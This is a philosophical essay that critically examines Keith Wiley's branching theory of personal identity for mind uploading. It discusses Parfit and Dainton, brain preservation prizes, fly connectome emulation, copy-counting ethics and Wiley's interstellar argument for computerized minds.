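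I doubt that the type account can support equal primacy. B and U share the type that P had when the scan ended only until their experiences differ, which could take a fraction of a second. After that, only their history connects them to P. The same is true in ordinary life. P on Tuesday has memories that she lacked on Monday, so by Wiley's definition she is a token of a new type. If people survive from Monday to Tuesday, survival cannot consist in remaining the same type.

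Wiley also says that types are eternal and exist even when nothing instantiates them. If so, P's type existed before her birth, and her death will not destroy it. This is no comfort to anyone who is dying. P wants somebody to go on living with her memories, and living people are tokens.

Goldwater (2021) argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, which could have many instances, as a book has many copies. The leading theories of identity treat a mind as a concrete individual, so he concludes that they are incompatible with uploading. If Goldwater is right, Wiley cannot simply drop the type account when it causes trouble, because he would then have to explain how a concrete person can continue in a new body. His strongest candidate for that explanation is the relation of memory.

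### A one-way relation

Equal primacy leads to a contradiction under the ordinary logic of identity. Identity is symmetric, so if x is y, then y is x. It is also transitive, so if x is y and y is z, then x is z.

1. B = P and U = P, by equal primacy.
2. P = U, from U = P by symmetry.
3. B = U, from B = P and P = U by transitivity.

But B and U are two people. B can have a headache while U feels fine.

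Wiley avoids this conclusion by rejecting symmetry. He treats personal identity as a relation that runs only from a later person to an earlier one, because memories are only of the past. B was P and U was P, but P was never B or U. Step 2 therefore fails, and it does not follow that B is U. He can still accept transitivity. If U later uploads and the result is V, then V was U, U was P, and so V was P.

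Parfit (1993), in *The Indeterminacy of Identity*, blocks the same inference in a different way, by saying that psychological continuity is transitive only in one direction in time. The chain from B to U goes back to P and then forward again, so it does not count. *Fission, sameness, and survival* argues that Parfit's definitions still allow his relation to hold between the branches, so that B would in a sense survive as U. Wiley's version has the advantage of ruling this out, because it builds the direction into the relation.

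Parfit also concluded from division that identity is not what matters in survival. He argued that P's relation to each descendant contains everything that matters, yet it cannot be identity, because one person cannot be identical with two. What matters is Relation R, which is psychological continuity and connectedness (direct links such as memories), whatever their cause. Parfit thought the question whether P would be B or U was empty, since we could know everything about the case without answering it. If we wanted an answer anyway, "neither" would be best, because choosing one would be arbitrary and "both" would either break transitivity or distort our concept of a person.

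Wiley changes the concept of identity but keeps the word, because people are deeply inclined to think in terms of identity. He blames the old puzzles on confusing personal identity with mathematical identity. But he and Parfit agree about almost everything that happens in the scanner, including that two people leave it, each fully connected to P and neither identical with the other. William Bauer, in a reply to Cerullo, concluded that branching identity is insufficiently justified and interprets such cases no better than Parfit does. Wiley does not answer Bauer in his 2023 paper. Bauer seems right about Wiley's version, at least, because "U was P" now means little more than that U came later and stands in Relation R to P.

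Cerullo makes a stronger claim. He holds that personal identity is the continuation of subjective experience, and that this experience continues in both branches. He rejected Parfit's solution because he thought Parfit denied the reality of conscious experience. This looks like a misreading, since Parfit says one can accept his account of identity and still believe that mental events are not physical. Wiley, by contrast, writes that the stream of consciousness is irrelevant to identity. He and Cerullo reach the same conclusion about B and U, but a relation of memory does not establish that P's experience continues in both.

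Wiley cites Heather Demarest, along with Cerullo and himself, for branching identity. *Fission May Kill You (But Not for the Reasons You Thought)* (Demarest 2016) is about a different question, which is why the two descendants are not identical to each other. The usual explanation is that they have contradictory properties at the same time, as when one is sitting and the other standing. Demarest argues that this explanation fails and that they are distinct simply because the original person branched. Wiley can accept her argument, but it does not support his claim that each descendant was the original person. Demarest considers it a deep puzzle why branching should be a problem for identity at all.

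David Lewis kept the ordinary logic in another way, by proposing that two people were present all along and shared one body until the division. *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* rejects this "multiple occupancy" and, like Wiley, uses types and tokens to allow one person to branch.

### What P should expect

Suppose B will wake in severe pain and U will wake in comfort. P wants to know how worried to be. Wiley says it is nonsense to ask who you will become, and that we should ask only who each later person was, partly because there is one past but no single future yet.

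This goes too far. "Who will win the election?" is a sensible question even though the future is uncertain. A one-way relation can also be read in reverse, as when we use "is a child of" to identify someone's children. If B and U will both be people who were P, then P can say that she will continue as both, but she cannot expect a single answer. She has reason to fear B's pain and to look forward to U's comfort, though the theory gives her no way to weigh one against the other.

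Wiley himself relies on this forward-looking concern. He advises anyone who does not want a descendant to wake up disappointed in the old body to insist on destructive uploading, "confident of their survival". Only a person who cares about her own future could use that advice. He might reply that P is only expressing a preference about what later people will remember, but people choose uploading because they want to survive, and he tells them that they will.

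The advice also depends on timing. In Parfit's Branch-Line Case, a scanner creates a replica on Mars but damages the traveller's heart, so that the traveller on Earth will die within days. Parfit denied that this is almost as bad as ordinary death. Wiley's relation is less reassuring. Before the scan, P can expect to continue on Mars, but once the branches have separated, B cannot, because U was P but was never B. So destructive uploading has to destroy the old brain before that brain has any experiences of its own. If the body wakes for even a minute, destroying it kills someone with as good a claim to be P as the upload has.

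*The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, from 2024, raises a wider problem about wanting to survive in this way. It argues that the usual reason for wanting to become posthuman makes sense only if identity is a further fact beyond our physical and psychological features, but the usual reason for thinking it possible assumes that identity consists only of those features. Wiley is open to this objection because he reduces identity to psychological links and still offers P survival. He could reply, with Parfit, that those links are worth wanting in themselves. P may reasonably care a great deal that somebody will remember her life and finish her work, but that may not be what she meant when she asked whether she would wake up.

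### Losing one's memories

A theory that rests identity on memory also has to account for people who lose their memories. The sharpest disagreement here is with Barry Dainton, who argues in *The Phenomenal Self* (2008) that we survive as long as our stream of experience continues, however drastically our psychology changes. He accounts for dreamless sleep by treating a person as a system of capacities for experience, which can persist while the person is experiencing nothing. Wiley's examples of sleep and cooled patients are therefore weaker objections to Dainton's view than to one that requires an unbroken stream.

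Dainton imagines a machine that separates continuity of experience from continuity of psychology. It replaces all of a person's memories and character without interrupting their experience, and the old psychology continues elsewhere. Dainton thinks it obvious that the person continues with the experience. Wiley finds it equally clear that the person continues with the psychology, because only that later individual will remember being the original. Dainton points out that we regard ourselves as the people in our dreams, even when those people have little of our psychology, and Wiley replies that we remember our dreams.

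But we forget most of our dreams. If someone has a nightmare and wakes with no memory of it, Wiley's reply leaves it unclear whose nightmare it was. His reply also relies on what the later person feels and believes about who they are, which Parfit considered poor evidence in such cases. Dainton's view has difficulties too. Gottlieb (2021) argues in *Persistence Without Personhood* that continuous experience is not enough for someone to survive as the same person. That suggests a middle position, in which the same subject of experience might come out of Dainton's machine as a different person.

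Amnesia and dementia make the question practical. In 2019, Wiley located identity in the memories a person holds in the present moment. Taken strictly, this brings back the brave officer problem. The general does not remember the flogging, so he was never the boy, and Wiley's identity relation is no longer transitive. If Wiley adopts Parfit's overlapping chains instead, the general was the boy, and a patient whose memories fade gradually through dementia remains the same person. Sudden and total amnesia would still break a chain made only of memories. Parfit notes that most people with amnesia keep their skills and much of their general knowledge, and he allows continuity of character and other traits to preserve identity even when memory is gone.

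Wiley could also use the distinction he and Koene drew in 2016 and say that a patient with advanced dementia has survived but lost much of their identity. Families usually see it that way. But if a person can survive without their memories, then survival does not consist in having them, and U's memories of being P are not enough to show that P survived the scan.

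## What his views imply for a future with brain emulation

Wiley ended his 2019 paper by warning against waiting for gradual replacement. He wrote that scan-and-copy will probably become feasible in the foreseeable future, but gradual replacement may take centuries longer, if it is possible at all. People who live in the interval and refuse scan-and-copy will die before gradual replacement is available. If he and Koene are right that the two procedures preserve a person equally well, those deaths will be needless.

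Wiley cited *Killed by bad philosophy* (Hayworth, 2010), an essay by Kenneth Hayworth, the co-founder and president of the Brain Preservation Foundation. In the essay's story, a man has an aneurysm that surgeons can reach only by cooling his brain to 10°C and stopping his blood flow for an hour. He refuses the operation because his neurons would stop communicating, which he considers death, and the aneurysm bursts a week later. Years afterwards his widow reads that the operation works, and their grown son concludes that bad philosophy killed his father. The operation is real, and Hayworth expects our grandchildren to say the same about everyone who turned down brain preservation. He counts gradual replacement among the "unrealistically complicated" procedures that people demand because they mistake their moment-to-moment sense of self for the whole person.

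The widow could learn from other patients' recoveries that her husband was wrong. Uploading could not provide such evidence, because an upload would report success whether or not the original person had survived. Hayworth predicts that after a few procedures people will stop asking whether the upload is really them. Perhaps they will, but that would not mean they had found the answer.

The warning is most persuasive for people who are already dying. Suppose a dying woman thinks there is a 10 percent chance that her preserved brain will one day be emulated, and a 30 percent chance that the emulation would be her. Preservation then gives her a 3 percent chance of living on, compared with none if she is buried, so she can reasonably choose it even if she doubts Wiley's theory. But Hayworth also imagines a woman in 2110 who walks into a hospital and has her brain set in plastic, sliced and scanned.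 If she is healthy and has the same doubts about identity, she is taking a 70 percent risk of losing the rest of her life, even if the technology works perfectly.

### The brain preservation prizes

Someone who accepts a pause in brain activity, but not a new brain, might hope to wait in cryonic storage until doctors can revive the old one. Wiley thinks this is unlikely to work. In *Implications of the BPF large mammal brain preservation prize*, Wiley (2018) explained that a brain begins to decay at death, so cryonics companies force antifreeze chemicals into it quickly and at high concentrations. The chemicals draw water out of the cells, which shrinks and deforms the brain. If that destroys the information in the wiring, no later technology can recover it.

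Researchers at the company 21st Century Medicine avoided the rush by first pumping in glutaraldehyde, a fixative that locks proteins together and stops all metabolism. The fixed brain stays stable for weeks, which leaves time to add the antifreeze slowly before cooling the brain for long-term storage. They won the foundation's small mammal prize in February 2016 for a rabbit brain preserved this way. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Newly invented Aldehyde-Stabilized Cryopreservation procedure wins Brain Preservation Prize* puts the award at $26,735 and adds that Shawn Mikula, who was developing a way to embed brains in plastic, came extremely close with a mouse brain. The same method won the large mammal prize in March 2018 for a pig brain.

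The foundation's standard requires every synaptic connection to remain intact and traceable under an electron microscope, according to Preserving Hope's *The Brain Preservation Foundation*. The winners did not have to revive an animal or read a memory from the tissue. Glutaraldehyde fixation is irreversible, so Wiley accepted that a brain preserved this way is dead in the ordinary sense and that uploading is the only realistic way to bring the person back. The prize announcement described the brain's connections as "presumed" to encode what a person knows, and a customer would be relying heavily on that presumption.

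People close to the foundation were cautious. *The prize win is a vindication of the idea of cryonics*, an opinion piece on its website, gave a "steadfast NO" to the question of whether cryonics companies should start offering the method at once. Conscious Entities' *Brain Preservation Prize* (2018), written by an adviser to the foundation, called the pig brain a remarkable achievement but doubted that the research would ever lead to anyone's survival.

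Wiley became more confident about uploading between the two prizes. In *Implications of the BPF small mammal brain preservation prize*, Wiley (2016) still called it "utterly speculative". By 2018 he expected engineers to solve the technical problems in "the coming decades, possibly centuries". If it takes centuries, scan-and-copy will come too late for anyone now alive who has not been preserved, so for people alive today the 2019 warning is in effect about preservation.

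### How far emulation has come

By late 2026, researchers had a complete wiring map of a fruit fly's central nervous system but nothing close to one for a human. Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced the map in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map is advancing neuroscience*. The Janelia research campus, Google and partners made it from a male fly, and it covers 166,700 neurons. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *果蝇版黑客帝国来了* (2026) that the work took ten years and required 44 person-years of manual proofreading.

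A human brain has roughly 516,000 times as many neurons, so proofreading it at the same rate per neuron would take nearly 23 million person-years. The amount of image data would also be a problem. At the five-nanometre resolution that Hayworth proposed, a 1.2-litre brain contains about 10²² image points, or ten billion terabytes at one byte each. Wiley may be right that the path consists of incremental improvements, but a great many of them remain.

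Artificial intelligence is speeding up some of this work. Wiley predicted that AI would advance brain research and so help bring about uploading (Faggella, 2015, *Can Consciousness Be Uploaded?*). Google's software helped trace the fly's neurons, and within two days of the map's publication a graduate student had used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make the map steer a virtual fly in the game Minecraft.

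Such demonstrations are easy to overrate. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, reviewed a wave of them and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". For example, the fly in his title had been overtrained on a single track of a music game and made little use of what it saw.

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, made a more serious attempt. It ran a model of 139,255 fly neurons and about 50 million synapses in a simulated body, which walked and groomed itself. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the model cannot form memories because it has no rules for changing its connections. A human emulation with this defect might keep its old memories but would resemble a patient who cannot form new ones. In 2019 Wiley listed such patients among the people for whom the case for lost identity is strongest.

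The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* also reports that models of the nematode worm reproduce specific behaviours and that researchers are now proofreading maps of several larval zebrafish brains. But no method has yet recorded individual spikes from more than 90 percent of an animal's neurons at once. This limitation weakens a reply Wiley gave to the philosopher Jesús Zamora Bonilla, who argued in 2017 that nobody will ever upload a mind.

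Bonilla compared decoding a brain to decoding a music CD without a CD player's software. Wiley (2018), in *Response to J. Bonilla's 'Your mind will never be uploaded to a computer'*, answered that investigators with both the disc and the player could probably work out how they operate, and that nothing in the brain is hidden from study. This is a fair answer for living brains, but a preserved brain is more like the disc alone, so investigators would have to learn how it used to work by studying living brains.

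Bonilla also argued that a mind, like digestion, is not information, and that an electronic copy could not really digest. Wiley replied that a simulated creature really does digest from its own point of view. But his reply works only if the creature has a point of view, which a critic of uploading need not accept.

Wiley proposed finding out how much detail an emulation needs by building models at a chosen level, such as the neural code, and moving to a finer level if they fail to reproduce the functions and behaviour of real brains. Tuthill and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, showed how such a test could mislead. They connected the wiring of a nematode worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial network to turn the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The hybrid walked very much like a fly. Realistic behaviour is therefore weak evidence of a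 faithful emulation unless researchers can also compare its internal activity with the brain's, which they cannot yet do neuron by neuron for whole brains.

### Watanabe's alternative

The fly research still supports part of Wiley's ordering. Laboratories now preserve, scan and simulate the nervous systems of small animals, while replacing individual neurons remains a remote prospect. But he compared only two routes, and the neuroscientist Masataka Watanabe has proposed another.

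The Uehiro Centre's *Would You Survive Brain Twinning?* describes how the procedure would work. Surgeons would cut the connections between the two halves of a patient's brain, as they already do for some severe epilepsy, and insert electrodes at the cut to link each living half to an artificial hemisphere. Watanabe hopes that consciousness will spread across each pair, as it normally seems to unite the two halves of a brain. Surgeons could then disconnect the artificial hemispheres and join them to each other, which would produce a complete digital mind without interrupting experience.

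If this became possible before gradual replacement, people who insist on continuous experience would not have to wait so long, and fewer people would die because they rejected scan-and-copy. It needs a living brain, so it would not help anyone who had already died. It would also still involve branching. Once the artificial halves have joined, there are three minds, or two if surgeons also reconnect the living halves, and the biological patient still dies of whatever illness led to the operation.

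The artificial hemispheres start out empty, and sharing experience with a living brain would not obviously give them that brain's memories. Dainton puts the continuity of experience first, so he might accept that an artificial mind was the patient if it had shared their last months but remembered nothing of their childhood, whereas Wiley would have reason to doubt it.

### How to count copies

If scan-and-copy works, societies will have to decide how to treat the uploads. In a 2016 interview, Wiley said that uploads should have full human rights and that the original body should not be favoured. He also considered a runaway trolley that will kill either five different people or six copies of one person. He counts each copy separately if they are awake, but they may count as only one if they are frozen and still identical.

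Six awake copies therefore outnumber the five people, while six frozen ones count as only one. Three awake and three frozen copies would count as four, which is still fewer than five. An emulation's stored backups would be frozen copies, so the rule sensibly implies that deleting a spare backup would harm nobody, although deleting the last one might kill someone.

It also makes the verdict depend on timing, so Wiley seems wise to have said only "may." Waking the six copies a minute before the trolley arrived would turn one life into six and reverse the decision. If a hospital planned to wake all six the next morning, someone who destroyed five of them overnight would, by this count, have killed no one.

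Equal primacy settles even less about property. Suppose the woman in the scanner owned a house and owed a bank £100,000. The person in the old body and the upload were both that woman, so they have equal claims to her one house. A court could divide its value, or toss a coin as in Wiley's blockchain essay. Unlike the house, the debt could belong in full to each of them, because both remember borrowing the money. If she had also committed a robbery, both would be guilty, and sentencing each to ten years would mean twenty years in prison for one crime.

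Wiley leaves such matters to lawyers. That is reasonable for the house, where any fair division would work, but lawyers could not settle the robbery without deciding what it means for two people to have committed one person's crime. In 2019 he also mentioned a greedy heir who asks a judge to label an upload a copy in order to inherit, and dismissed this as exploiting the law for money. But an heir could sincerely believe that the parent had died, and the judge would still have to rule.

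Ending one branch is harder still. Suppose the woman signs a form before a nondestructive scan, agreeing that staff may painlessly end the old body's life afterwards. The person in that body wakes up and refuses. She signed the form, but patients can normally withdraw consent, and the upload, who signed it too, has no authority over her. If both have full human rights, the form probably can't be enforced once she wakes.

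### Minds and purpose in the universe

Wiley also wants uploading for a reason that does not depend on anyone's personal survival. He gave it in a few older essays, but he warns on his website that many of these were in effect "written by a person who no longer exists", because his views have since changed.

In *Implications of Computerized Intelligence on Interstellar Travel*, Wiley (2011) argued that humans will probably never travel to the stars in biological form. People sent probes to the Moon before they went themselves, because machines need no food or air. He expected human-level AI or uploading to exist before anyone can build a starship, which would make a human crew pointless. He preferred uploads to AI because uploads would be more than tools: "It is us." His theory of identity makes this easier in a way he did not mention, since one person could go to ten stars and also stay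 at home.

He made this part of a 15-step argument in *Mind Uploading and the Question of Life, the Universe, and Everything* (Wiley, 2018), which had appeared in shorter form in 2015. The argument runs roughly as follows. Nothing can have a purpose without conscious beings. Computerized minds could settle the galaxy within a few million years, yet nobody has arrived here, so intelligent species must be extremely rare. Humanity may therefore be responsible for almost all the purpose in the galaxy. Sooner or later, disaster will strike any species that stays around one star. Humanity must spread to other stars to survive, and it needs computerized minds to do that, so developing them is one of civilization's highest priorities.

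The first step of Wiley's argument is too weak to support his conclusion. He claims only that any purpose would require consciousness, not that the universe has a purpose. Even if consciousness is necessary for purpose, creating more conscious beings need not be the most important goal. Much would depend on what their lives were like, and a galaxy full of miserable minds would satisfy the argument as it stands.

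The argument also gives only a weak reason to prefer uploading to AI, because conscious AI could sustain purpose just as well. Wiley answers that uploads would preserve the human way of being conscious and give humanity its own share in the purpose of the universe. This goal is more partisan than the one he began with. Conscious AI would also raise its own moral questions, which Wiley touched on in a 2014 article for Humanity+, *'Interstellar' Might Depict AI Slavery*.

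Wiley takes seriously the objection that AI could cause human extinction. He recommends reasonable caution, but thinks that a country that gave up the technology would leave it to others, and that avoiding it would keep humanity on a single planet, exposed to every other disaster. The second reply is a reason to develop AI eventually, but not to develop it quickly. If settling the galaxy takes millions of years, spending an extra century on making AI safe would delay it very little, and the added risk from asteroids or supernovae would be tiny. Wiley could point to war and other human-made dangers, which he considers more serious than natural ones. But he would then have to show that a century of those dangers is riskier than building AI sooner, and he doesn't make that comparison in the essay.
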